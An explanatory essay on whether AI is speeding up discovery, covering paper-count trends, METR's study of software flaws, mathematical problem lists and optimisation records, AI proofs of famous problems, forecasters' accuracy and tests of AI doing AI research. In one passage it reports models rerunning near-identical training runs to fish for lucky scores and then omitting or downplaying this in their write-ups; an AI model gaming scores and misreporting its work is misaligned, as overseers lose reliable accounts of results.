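In *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?*, Harrison (2024) looked for indirect evidence in AI itself. According to the "burden of knowledge" theory, as a field matures, researchers must learn more before they can contribute, so they specialise, work in larger teams and cite more earlier work. Harrison examined 5,186 papers from 12 long-established journals and conferences and 1,422 prominent papers from the preprint server arXiv, dated 1983 to 2023. The average numbers of authors and references per paper both rose, and rose faster in the arXiv papers.

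Aaron Scher commented that changing academic customs could explain both trends. For example, if universities expect graduate students to publish more papers, students can meet the target by joining each other's projects. Scher also suspected that the number of AI papers had grown faster than the number of researchers, which would make ideas look *easier* to find. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and called the result weak evidence for something already likely on other grounds. Harrison's example was the growing size of teams on patents, which academic customs cannot explain.

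*Shifting norms in scholarly publications* (2025) strengthens Scher's objection. Across 17 million papers in 23 fields, author counts rose along with the volume of publications, which the paper links to a system that rewards researchers for publishing more. Harrison's data cannot separate the effect of those rewards from a growing burden of knowledge, since neither trend shows how many hours went into a result or how much it improved AI.

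Lu and colleagues suggest that ideas might also run out because a field that converges on one approach has less variety left to recombine. They treated each noun as an idea if at least ten papers used it in two consecutive years. The share of new nouns rose and then fell after both AlexNet and the transformer. The number of nouns in use also dropped below its expected ceiling, modestly after AlexNet and severely after the transformer. Researchers switched between AI, systems and theory 918,862 times, and 54% of those switches were into AI.

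Nouns are a weak measure of new ideas, because researchers can coin a word without discovering anything and can describe discoveries in familiar words. Lu and colleagues also say that the period since 2022 is too short to be sure of the latest decline. AI capabilities grew rapidly during the years when they found the variety of research shrinking, so any shortage of new ideas has not yet visibly slowed progress. A shortage could still delay the next paradigm, but no one can test that with their data until one arrives.

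### What AI-written papers do to the counts

Language models now make all these records harder to interpret. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) reports that researchers who appear to use these models post 36% more papers a month on arXiv, 53% more on the biology server bioRxiv and 60% more on the social science server SSRN. In mathematics, disclosed AI use rose from about 1% of preprints in March 2026 to 14% in August. These estimates partly depend on detecting AI-written text. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (2026), for example, compares the word choice in abstracts from before 2023 with that in GPT-3.5's rewrites of them. The more productive researchers may also have adopted the tools first, so the tools may not account for the whole difference.

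If a researcher writes a third more papers but makes the same number of discoveries, paper counts and output per researcher will both rise, wrongly suggesting that progress has sped up and that ideas have become easier to find. Longer reference lists are also weaker evidence of how much researchers had to learn, because a model can produce references that nobody has read.

Some references in recent papers do not exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that papers in four large collections contained 146,932 invented citations in 2025, assuming that the trend up to August continued. Most of the affected papers had a few invented citations among many real ones, so removing obviously fake papers would not solve the problem. *The Case of the Mysterious Citations* (2026) found no invented citations in the 2021 conference papers it checked, but several in the papers from each 2025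 conference. None of the papers disclosed using AI to produce citations, although all four conferences required authors to acknowledge AI use.

Peer review may also filter papers less well than it used to. In the reviews that Lu and colleagues analysed, reviewers' average confidence in their own judgements fell from 3.9 to 2.9 out of 5 between 2017 and 2025. Lu and colleagues suggest that conferences struggle to find experts for so many submissions.

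Forecasters can reduce the distortion by tracking each topic's share of papers instead of the raw count, because a general rise in output then cancels out. This works only if AI tools increase output by about the same proportion in every topic. The increase may be uneven. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* describes a study of 41 million papers in which scientists who used AI published more but covered a narrower range of topics.

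## Discoveries made with AI in 2026

Discoveries are harder to mass-produce than papers, because other people can check whether a proof is valid or a program contains a flaw. In April 2025, Dwarkesh Patel remarked that language models had memorised nearly every known fact but had apparently made no new discoveries. By the summer of 2026, companies were regularly announcing AI discoveries, but the announcements did not show whether people and machines together were discovering more than before. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?*, published on 14 August 2026, compares public records of checkable discoveries from before and after the start of 2026.

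METR took existing time series, such as the number of flaws reported in a program each year, and looked for a change in slope around January 2026, when it thought the effects of AI might become visible. It counted every discovery, whether or not anyone credited AI. This avoids dividing credit between a person and a model, and it includes work in which AI only made a person faster. However, any change in slope may have a cause other than AI. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warned that mistakes probably remained despite its checks.

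METR found a sharp acceleration in the discovery of software flaws and a probable one in mathematics. It found no clear change in optimisation, the search for faster programs and better solutions to fixed problems.

### Software flaws

When someone reports a security flaw in a program, it usually receives a public identifier called a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures). METR counted these for four software makers. The rates below assume that the pace of early 2026 continued for the rest of the year:

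| Software | 2025 | 2026 so far | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Share marked as found with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8.3 times | 42% |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts internet traffic | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 10.9 times | 46% |
| Firefox, a web browser | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 11% |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 1.3% |

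The role of AI is clearest for cURL and OpenSSL. Another nine of OpenSSL's 39 flaws have a link to AI that METR could not verify. Microsoft credits AI with finding only 26 flaws, so either many finders used AI without saying so or something else caused most of the rise. In July, Microsoft told customers to expect more security fixes as AI helped defenders find more problems, which supports the first explanation.

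Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones. cURL was an exception. Its flaws rated above "Low" rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than six months. Only three of those 14 were marked as found by AI.

The number of flaws that attackers are known to have used grew much more slowly. The security company VulnCheck counted 45% more new CVEs in the first half of 2026 than in the previous six months, but only 10% more exploited ones, so the ratio of exploited to new flaws fell by about a quarter. Attackers often start using a flaw months or years after its disclosure, so the gap may close. It could also last if AI mostly finds flaws of little use to attackers, or if maintainers now fix them sooner. Forecasters can use the total to track how well AI searches code and the number of exploited flaws to track the damage.

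A high rate of discovery may also be temporary. Old programs contain flaws that accumulated over decades, and once AI has found most of them, the rate could fall even as the models improve.

### Open problems on fixed lists

Mathematicians submitted 743 combinatorics papers to arXiv in July 2026, compared with 377 in January and a monthly average of 368 in 2025. METR did not treat these figures as a count of discoveries. *Where is the acceleration of science?* (June 2026) found that papers in arXiv's main AI category had more than quadrupled in recent years, while the average category had sped up only a little.

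METR got better evidence from lists of unsolved problems that mathematicians had published in advance. The table shows how many each list contained and how many had dated solutions when METR wrote:

| List | Entries | Solved before 2026 | Solved with AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Hilbert's problems, 1900 | 28 | 12 | 0 |
| Stephen Smale's problems, 1998 | 18 | 4 | 1 |
| Millennium Prize Problems, 2000 | 7 | 1 | 0 |
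| Open Problems Project, on computational geometry | 78 | 17 | 0 |
| Ben Green's problems, in circulation since 2018 | 101 | 13 | 2, one of them in part |

The problem solved from Smale's list was the Jacobian conjecture, which says that a system of polynomial formulas is reversible if it meets a certain condition. Alpöge and the model Claude Fable found a counterexample showing that the condition is not enough in three or more dimensions. Liam Price and GPT-5.4 Pro settled a question from Green's list about sieves, which are procedures that cross out whole numbers according to their remainders. OpenAI's model Astra answered half of another question on the list by constructing a "non-sofic" group, an algebraic structure that rearrangements of finite sets cannot approximate.

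A list of problems made in advance is better evidence than an announcement. It meets two of the tests for an indicator, because nobody could choose its entries to suit the result and the unsolved problems stay on it. It also provides a past rate for comparison. Mathematicians solved 13 problems on Green's list from 2019 to 2025, or just under two a year. An announcement has none of these features. OpenAI released 706 significant results at once in October 2026, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, but a success rate can't be calculated from successes alone.

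By August the fixed lists still gave only weak evidence of acceleration, as METR acknowledged. The old rate would predict 1.15 solutions to Green's problems between January and mid-August. Three appeared, counting the half-solved problem as one and including another that METR did not attribute to AI. If solutions arrived at random at the old average rate, three or more would appear in a period that long about 11% of the time.

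Longer lists would reduce the role of chance but bring other difficulties. The mathematician Thomas Bloom keeps a website that records the status of hundreds of mathematical problems left by Paul Erdős. METR found an increase in solutions in 2026, many of them from AI, but also an earlier increase in 2024 that it could not explain. It had to infer the dates of the solutions from the papers Bloom cites, and Bloom warns that the site is not a record of when each problem was solved. In April 2026 Bloom posted a list of the ten most important Erdős problems. OpenAI announced a solution to one of them, the unit distance conjecture, on 20 May.

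Counting all conjectures would be even less informative. METR quotes the mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who predicted in August that mathematicians would have at least a million proven conjectures and solved problems by the end of the year. Such a total depends mostly on what counts as a conjecture, since a model can generate new ones as quickly as it proves them.

### Optimisation records

METR's third group consists of seven records that people have been trying to improve for years:

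| Record | What improves | Recent progress |
|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular since September 2025, after a slow eight months |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94% accuracy | An AI system cut the 2.59-second record by about 23% |
| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
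| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning and scheduling problems | Gains of 13%, 8.6%, 13.1% and 0.6% in the releases of 2022 to 2025 |
| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of similar problems | Most improvements came in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Playing strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year since 2013 |
| Matrix multiplication | Exponent in the number of steps needed for very large tables | From 2.3737 to 2.371339 since 2010 |

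AI contributed to both training contests, but neither shows a clear break in its trend. The chess program Stockfish has the cleanest measurement, because a third party plays every new version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, so only changes to the program can raise its rating. A language model is credited in one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. The data for Gurobi, an optimization solver, are less conclusive because it has one release a year and the 2026 release was not yet out.

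The matrix multiplication record shows how little was left to gain in some of these series. Multiplying two tables with n rows and n columns takes about n^ω steps, ignoring overhead. For n = 1,000, the fall in the exponent ω between 1969 and 1990 cut the number of steps about twentyfold, while the improvements since 2010 would cut it by less than 2%.

METR had expected more new records because in January 2026 Yuksekgonul and colleagues reported them on all five optimisation problems they tried, using a simple model and very little computing power. If that result was typical, established records should have started to fall quickly.

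### Possible reasons for the difference

METR offers four explanations, none of which it has tested. One is increased spending on finding software flaws. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would donate up to $100 million worth of access to its model Mythos Preview for finding and fixing such flaws, and other companies have similar programmes. Fear of attackers equipped with AI may also have led organisations to pay for more searches by traditional methods. If spending explains the jump, a comparable investment in Stockfish or Gurobi would produce one there too. The NanoGPT speedrun is evidence against this explanation. The AI researcher Jerry Tworek observed that people had used a great many tokens on the contest and achieved little.

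Some fields may suit language models better than others, but automatic checking does not explain why optimisation lagged behind. A computer can check software flaws and formal proofs, which makes them good training material, and it can also time a program or measure a compressed file. The difference may come from what each series counts. Every new flaw adds one to the total, however minor, while a record changes only when someone beats the best result so far. A model that works as well as a good engineer could find hundreds of flaws without improving a record that good engineers have worked on for a decade.

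Companies may also keep some discoveries secret. METR considers this plausible for methods that make AI cheaper to train, and some developers limit how much their public models help with such work. Secrecy is a poor explanation for the flat trends in chess and file compression, because an AI company would get some publicity from announcing a record there and gain little from hiding it.

Finally, poor data may hide an acceleration, because errors in dates spread a sudden rise over several years. This may well apply to the Erdős problems, but it cannot explain why Stockfish shows no acceleration, since its record is more precise than that of any series that sped up.

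### The famous problems solved after August

When METR published its study, six of the seven Millennium Prize Problems were open. The Clay Mathematics Institute had selected the seven problems in 2000 and offered $1 million for each. METR also quotes Anthropic's description of a result on one of the open problems, the Riemann hypothesis. A staff member with no mathematical training had asked Claude to "take a real stab" at it. That result came before the proof of November 2026, and METR still listed the hypothesis as unsolved.

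The Navier–Stokes problem was the first of the six to be solved. The Navier–Stokes equations describe the motion of fluids, and the problem is whether a smooth three-dimensional flow can break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), released on 8 September, contains a proof that it can, along with a version in Lean. A week earlier, OpenAI had heard rumours that someone had solved two Millennium problems, and it set its agents to work on all the open ones and a few others. In a passage that Willison quotes, the company says its agents solved Navier–Stokes about 88 hours after the first ones started. Checking the proof in Lean took another 17 hours. The agents produced about 300 billion tokens, 130 billion of them on Navier–Stokes.

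OpenAI tested its agents on a fixed list, the six open Millennium problems, and announced a solution to one. Because the number of attempted problems is known, this announcement is more informative than a list of successes alone, although OpenAI ran the test itself.

The proof added an outside force to the fluid. The official wording allows this, but Scientific American reported that some experts considered it a loophole and doubted that the method could work without the force. On 20 November Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster announced a stronger solution. It needs no outside force, as the mathematician Terence Tao explained that month in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity*. Buckmaster accuses OpenAI of copying an approach that he and Alpöge had spent months developing. OpenAI denies that it had access to their work.

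In October AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a basic assumption of theoretical computer science. The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, the problem of finding true-or-false values for n variables that satisfy a set of conditions, each involving three of the variables. Trying every combination takes 2^n attempts. The hypothesis held that, for some fixed c above zero, any algorithm needs at least 2^(cn) steps in the worst case. OpenAI released an algorithm that beats every such bound, with a machine-checked proof. Other researchers posted simpler proofs within days, the computer scientist Lance Fortnow notes in *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) describes a separate refutation, the core of which was found by an internal Claude model without human input.

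In November OpenAI released an AI-generated algorithm for linear programming, which finds the best value of a quantity, such as profit, under linear constraints. The algorithm is *strongly polynomial*, meaning that the number of arithmetic steps it needs grows only moderately with the number of variables and constraints, and does not depend on how many digits the numbers have. Sophie Huiberts, in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* (2026), ranks finding such an algorithm among the two big open problems in optimisation.

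On 20 November, Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. Bernhard Riemann had conjectured in 1859 that the zeta function equals zero only at the negative even numbers and at points on a single vertical line. Those zeros determine how evenly the prime numbers are spread. Two groups of Lean specialists confirmed the proof the next day, according to International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge and Claude also proved a generalised version, which Jonathan Keating of the University of Oxford called "vastly more important" in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics' greatest challenge*.

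### How the later results change METR's findings

The results make METR's middle finding, that mathematics had probably sped up, much more certain. In 2026, AI helped to solve four of the problems on Smale's list, as many as mathematicians had solved in the previous 28 years: the Riemann hypothesis, the Navier–Stokes problem, the Jacobian conjecture and whether linear programming has a strongly polynomial algorithm. Two of the six Millennium problems that METR counted as open now have solutions.

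AI companies targeted the Millennium problems because they are famous, so these lists probably exaggerate how much the rest of mathematics has sped up. The Open Problems Project is less famous and may be a better guide, and by August AI had solved none of its 78 problems. Fixed lists can also miss important results. For example, the Exponential Time Hypothesis is on none of the five lists in METR's study.

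A forecaster also cannot credit AI with the whole change. Understanding AI reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft proof of the Riemann hypothesis without AI and had shared it with colleagues months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians are still checking the proof. If it is correct, people would have proved the hypothesis at about the same time without AI.

METR's finding on practical optimisation still holds. An algorithm can be better on paper without running faster on any problem people have, as the matrix multiplication method of 1990 showed. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old 3-SAT algorithm takes 2^(0.4n) steps on a problem with n variables and a new one takes 2^(10n/log₂ n). The new one is faster only when log₂ n exceeds 25, so n must be more than 33 million. At that size either algorithm would need 2 to the power of 13 million steps in the worst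 case, far more than any computer could perform.

The same caution applies to linear programming. Gurobi's program solves many linear programs to reach each answer, and the methods it already uses are fast in practice. Someone would have to implement the new algorithm and time it against those methods. If it helps, the gain should show up in Gurobi's next releases.

### What forecasters expected

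In 2016 Katja Grace asked AI researchers when machines would reach 32 milestones, and 352 replied. Grace repeated the survey with the same wording in 2022. The two mathematical milestones were proving new theorems worthy of a top journal and matching the best competitors in the Putnam, a mathematics contest for North American university students. Alexander's *Through a Glass Darkly* lists the median answers from both years.

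In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute, which runs forecasting tournaments, asked a panel of more than 330 experts to estimate the chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium problem by 2027, 2030 and 2040. Sixty *superforecasters*, people with excellent records in earlier tournaments, also took part. The institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts* gives the wording of the question.

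| Forecast | Prediction | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Grace's survey, 2016: theorems for top journals | 2066 | 2026 |
| Grace's survey, 2022: the same | 2037 | 2026 |
| Grace's survey, 2016: best Putnam competitors | 2051 | 2025 |
| Grace's survey, 2022: the same | 2027 | 2025 |
| Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, early 2025: a Millennium problem | Perhaps in a year and a half | September 2026 |
| Expert panel, 2025: a Millennium problem with AI's help by 2030 | 20% | Solved in 2026, not yet officially recognised |
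| Superforecasters: any further Millennium problem by the end of 2026 | 10% | Riemann hypothesis, November 2026 |
| Terence Tao: AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis | 2050 | November 2026 |

Two of the outcome dates involve some judgement. AI arguably proved a theorem worthy of a top journal in May 2026, with the unit distance conjecture, and certainly did so by September. In November 2025, DeepSeek's paper on DeepSeekMath-V2 reported a score of 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, in which the best human had scored 90. The problems had been public for almost a year, so this was not quite the same test as a new contest.

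The 2022 survey's forecasts were much closer than those from 2016. The forecast for theorems moved 29 years earlier and the one for the Putnam 24 years earlier, while the typical milestone moved three years later. Researchers had noticed that mathematics was advancing unusually fast, but they still underestimated its pace. They were also poor at predicting the order of milestones in general. Alexander found a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 between the order they expected and the order in which AI reached them.

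Forecasts on prediction sites were also too cautious. The community forecast for isinlor's (2020) Metaculus question, *Will the next Millennium Prize Problem be solved by AI?*, later stood at 38%, and Manifold's *Will Artificial Intelligence solve a Millennium Prize Problem before 2030?* showed 31%. The short-range forecasts were better. In clearthis and Caracoa's *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, forecasters gave a 1% chance of a solution before July 2025, and none came.

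The rules make some of these forecasts hard to score. The panel's question requires recognition by the Clay Institute, which waits at least two years after publication and requires general acceptance by mathematicians. Dan Mayland, the superforecaster in the institute's interview, therefore gave 2027 only a 2% chance, and will be right even though the mathematics was finished in 2026. Recognition took seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier. A delay that long would push recognition of the Navier–Stokes solution past 2030. The Clay Institute has not decided whether to award the Riemann prize, and its president, Martin Bridson, points out that the rules date from "a pre-AI era."

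Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem?* (2024) is stricter still, requiring that an AI system work independently and that its proof appear in a peer-reviewed journal. The median forecast among only 17 forecasters was December 2035. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof may not qualify even after publication, because the European Mathematical Society's *EMS statement on Navier–Stokes announcement* (2026) notes that the paper acknowledges joint work by mathematicians and AI models.

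Even so, the panel's 20% looks too low. AI Impacts found that about one in 170 older conjectures was solved each year. At that rate, the chance that somebody would solve at least one of the six open problems between September 2025 and the end of 2030 was 17%, so the panel's forecast was barely higher than the historical record suggested for people working without AI. Mayland gave 40%, mainly because of Hassabis's statement, while wondering whether it was hyperbole. Hassabis was wrong only about which company would do it. One success does not make company leaders reliable forecasters, since they have reasons to exaggerate and people remember the predictions that came true. But Hassabis, unlike the panel, could see unpublished results.

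Forecasters have predicted benchmark results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that the median forecast was mostly accurate for five tests related to AI research. Forecasters have no trend to extend for an open problem, though they did have a brief warning about the Riemann hypothesis. On 6 October OpenAI announced a proof of the weaker quasi-Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had regarded as a stepping stone, and the full proof followed 45 days later.

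### Whether a solved problem shows understanding

On 11 September 2026, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics, published a declaration against using famous problems as benchmarks for AI (Tao 2026, *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*). The signatories accept that AI can now solve major problems in many fields, but argue that solving a problem is "only a tool and proxy" for the real goal, conceptual understanding. People who work on a hard problem invent concepts, train students and come across new questions, often without solving it. This may stop if machines supply the answers first. Hugo Duminil-Copin, one of the signatories, compares getting answers this way to reaching the top of Everest by airdrop (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI's methods*).

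More than 7,200 people had signed by 16 September. Bumiller reports in *Why one of the world's greatest mathematicians is on a 'war footing'* that Tao has since described himself as on a "war footing", fears that companies use AI mainly to test their models, and worries that young mathematicians may lose years of work.

Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) contains two objections. M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding matters most but points out that universities have long rewarded mathematicians for the number of papers they publish, so it would be strange to blame machines for doing well by that measure. Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind argues that understanding has always been selective, since mathematicians routinely use theorems whose proofs they don't fully understand. The proof that classifies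 the finite simple groups, for example, is thousands of pages long, more than any individual can master.

The best reply comes from Gowers (2026), a Fields medallist, in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*. He describes a spectrum of mathematicians, from those who solve problems in order to understand to those who seek understanding in order to solve problems. For the second group, a solution is the goal itself. Gowers thinks mathematics has benefited from having both, and he does not want to tell many colleagues that their temperament is wrong. This answers the declaration's claim about what mathematics is for, but not its warning about what may be lost. Gowers supports that warning by recalling how, as a child, he tried and failed to prove Fermat's Last Theorem but learned a good deal about sequences.

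Gowers leads a group in Cambridge that tried to automate theorem proving by working out how people find proofs. Language models then learned to prove interesting theorems without using any of the group's insights. Solving hard problems evidently does not require a theory of how mathematicians think, so a solved problem gives forecasters only weak evidence that a system thinks as mathematicians do.

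It is also uncertain whether the solutions contain new ideas. In March 2026 Tao had said that mathematicians prize problems like the Riemann hypothesis partly because they expect a proof to need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. Keating says that OpenAI's proof of the quasi-Riemann hypothesis combines many things "that people had toyed with" but had never put together. Keating's first impression of the full proof was that it used "completely different ingredients". James Maynard, also at Oxford, thinks it is too early to say how much of it is new theory. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London, who helped to verify the proof, says that mathematicians know it is correct but do not yet understand it.

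According to Understanding AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky described the Riemann hypothesis as the one mathematical result that people had named in advance as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI. In the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a scenario in which an AI converts the solar system into computing hardware to prove the hypothesis. The actual proof needed no such hardware, so either the problem was easier than Bostrom's scenario assumed or machines found a better way to approach it. Understanding AI raises the possibility that the ability behind the proof extends little beyond mathematics and programming, and that the same models would struggle with tasks such as planning a wedding.

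## AI systems as inventors of training methods

A better training method matters more to timelines than a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which does little to improve the model that helped to find it. Developers can use the method to build the next model, which may then be better at inventing training methods. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers about this possibility, held in August and September 2025. One participant's milestone was an AI that proposes a new paradigm for *post-training*, the stages that follow a model's first training on text, and verifies at scale that it works.

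Most participants expected AI to reach this point gradually. Seventeen described models first becoming very good at programming, then taking over parts of research, and finally running whole research projects. The sample probably leans towards people who take the idea seriously, because 157 of the 182 researchers invited did not take part and some of those who did had published on the subject.

The effect on a forecast depends on how strongly one improvement speeds up the next. Suppose an improvement leads, through faster research, to a further improvement k times as large, which leads to another k times as large as that, and so on. If k is below 1, the total is

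1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k)

If each improvement leads to another k times as large, the total is twice the original improvement when k = 0.5 and ten times when k = 0.9. If k is 1 or more, the total has no limit, which is roughly what people mean by an intelligence explosion. *When AI starts writing itself*, an article in the online AI publication Transformer, cites interviews in which researchers expected automated research to speed up progress by a factor of 2 to 20. Davidson considers even larger effects possible.

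### Tests against human researchers

Epoch AI came closest to testing the interviewee's milestone. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes how Epoch AI asked models to match a recent human invention they had never seen. The invention, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), is a post-training method in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each received 3,000 GPU hours and a strong existing method to improve on, but no internet access.

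Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's gain but made training much slower. At similar training times, Sol achieved only 15% of that gain, apparently by copying older methods. Fable 5's method failed to improve performance. Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better score by chance. Fable 5 wrote in its notes that it did this "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but it mentioned the repeats only in passing in its write-up, and Sol did not mention them in its own.

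Newer models that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training still did not match its result. GPT-6 Astra did best, partly reconstructing the method. Claude Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO but gave up after several failed experiments. These models therefore had difficulty implementing good ideas as well as coming up with them.

SDPO is a demanding comparison because Epoch AI picked a human invention that was already known to work. Most new methods that people try would probably also achieve little of its gain. One invention is too small a sample to show how often AI would succeed.

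In July 2026 Peter Kirgis and colleagues tested AI agents on research without a target score. Normal Tech's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, the team's own account, says they gave agents the main questions of two unpublished AI papers to work on for six days. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both. R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment* reports scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

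The agents, which used Claude Opus 4.8, read the literature and ran hundreds of experiments without help. They proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of results from poor or artificial data. Automated reviews that the agents requested found many of the faults that the experts later criticised. The agents responded mostly by adding caveats, and stopped after spending $1,130 and $1,235 of their $3,000 budgets for model use. The reviewers knew that AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach to the question, but they rejected the papers for basic faults such as weak experimental design and unsupported conclusions.

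The third test gave a much more favourable result. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) defined *research taste* as the ability to choose problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tested the last two. The model under test planned each experiment, a second model coded and ran it, and the first model used the results to plan the next one. There were eight tasks, such as selecting training data, and each attempt could use up to 40 hours on a single H100 graphics processor. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 experts to work under the same conditions, at least two per task, and compared the models with the best human attempt at each.

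Their main measure is a ratio:

compute multiplier = compute the expert needed to reach a score/compute the model needed to reach it

If the expert took 40 hours to reach a final score and the model reached it in 20, the multiplier is 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. An attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert's. The multiplier of the best models doubled every 14 months until December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

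The quality of the final results improved much more slowly, doubling every 14.6 months with no significant acceleration. Both trends can hold because extra experiments bring diminishing returns. Late in an attempt, many hours of computing may raise the score only slightly, so a model that plans a little better can save many hours without scoring much higher.

### Why the results differ

The models differed between the tests, but the tasks must account for much of the difference in results. Claude Opus 4.8, which wrote the two rejected papers, had a multiplier of 0.84 in TasteVal, close to that of the best human experts.

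One important difference is whether the model receives a reliable score. Jaffe and Sherburn repeated four of their tasks without telling the models how the results would be scored. Claude Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and an older model's fell by a similar proportion. With only four tasks, neither drop was statistically significant. The experts had worked with the scores, so the result also does not show how people would have performed without them.

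In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents invent training methods to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour, such as deception, that existing benchmarks can measure. The agents' best methods beat those of 28 experienced researchers, who had up to eight hours each. Giving the agents human ideas to start from did not improve their results.

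In another experiment at Anthropic, agents looked for ways to train a strong model using a weaker one as its teacher. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak teacher's performance and that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers had closed 23% after seven days of adjusting four older methods. The agents worked a combined 800 hours, so the comparison partly reflects how many more attempts they could make.

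AI does worse when it has to judge an idea before anyone has tried it. Anthropic's TASTE benchmark, which is unrelated to TasteVal, contains 92 pairs of proposals for safety research. Claude Fable 5 chose the same proposal as experienced researchers 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other human researchers. Guessing would give 50%.

None of these experiments has produced a clearly new kind of method. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the models' final submissions by originality. Some only tuned a known recipe, others combined published components, and a few changed the structure of a component, but none contained a component new to the literature. The AI company Prime Intellect had newer models work on a training problem without internet access, and all the winning ingredients again resembled published ones.

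But the human experts in TasteVal did not invent anything either. Of their submissions, 20% tuned a known recipe, 72% combined published components and 8% modified one. Recombining known methods was therefore the normal way for both people and AI to do well on these tasks. An AI that does only this could speed up a large part of AI research long before it proposes a new paradigm.

The models' weakness at judging evidence may be a greater obstacle. In the TasteVal records that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the best human experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment. The models in Epoch AI's test repeated theirs, but used the random variation to inflate their scores. People still have to check such results, which takes some of the time that AI saves.

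### What the companies report

OpenAI asked its researchers who had contributed the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra. Most of the ideas came from people, according to the Russian technology site iXBT in *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Post-training and safety staff said that people had come up with all the main ideas and that models had helped carry them out. Some researchers working on the first stage of training had developed solutions with the company's coding agent, and one said that the agent had suggested important ideas.

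METR also found that AI at Anthropic mostly assisted researchers and seldom worked independently. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company and conducted about fifteen interviews. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at 1.9 times their earlier pace. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of this speed-up, as Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts. Other reasonable ways of analysing the models' scores gave estimates between 1.1 and 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

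Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), released in October, reached a more cautious conclusion about Google DeepMind, finding no significant overall acceleration of AI research. According to iXBT's *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения* (2026), AI wrote more than 75% of the production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human editing. iXBT also reports that the company's capability index, which combines 92 tests, had grown faster since April, but the difference was not statistically significant.

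The three companies' figures are less contradictory than the headlines suggest:

| Company | Earlier pace | Recent pace | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, as estimated by METR | Before October 2025 | Since October 2025 | 1.9 |
| Google DeepMind | 0.091 index points a month | 0.118 a month since April 2026 | 1.3 |
| OpenAI | 14 index points a year, Epoch AI's estimate since late 2024 | 16.4 a year since August 2025 | 1.2 |

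The indices and periods differ, so the ratios are only roughly comparable. OpenAI's two periods also overlap, which tends to hide any acceleration. Google's finding does not rule out a speed-up of 1.3, because a few months of noisy scores are too little data to distinguish it from no change.

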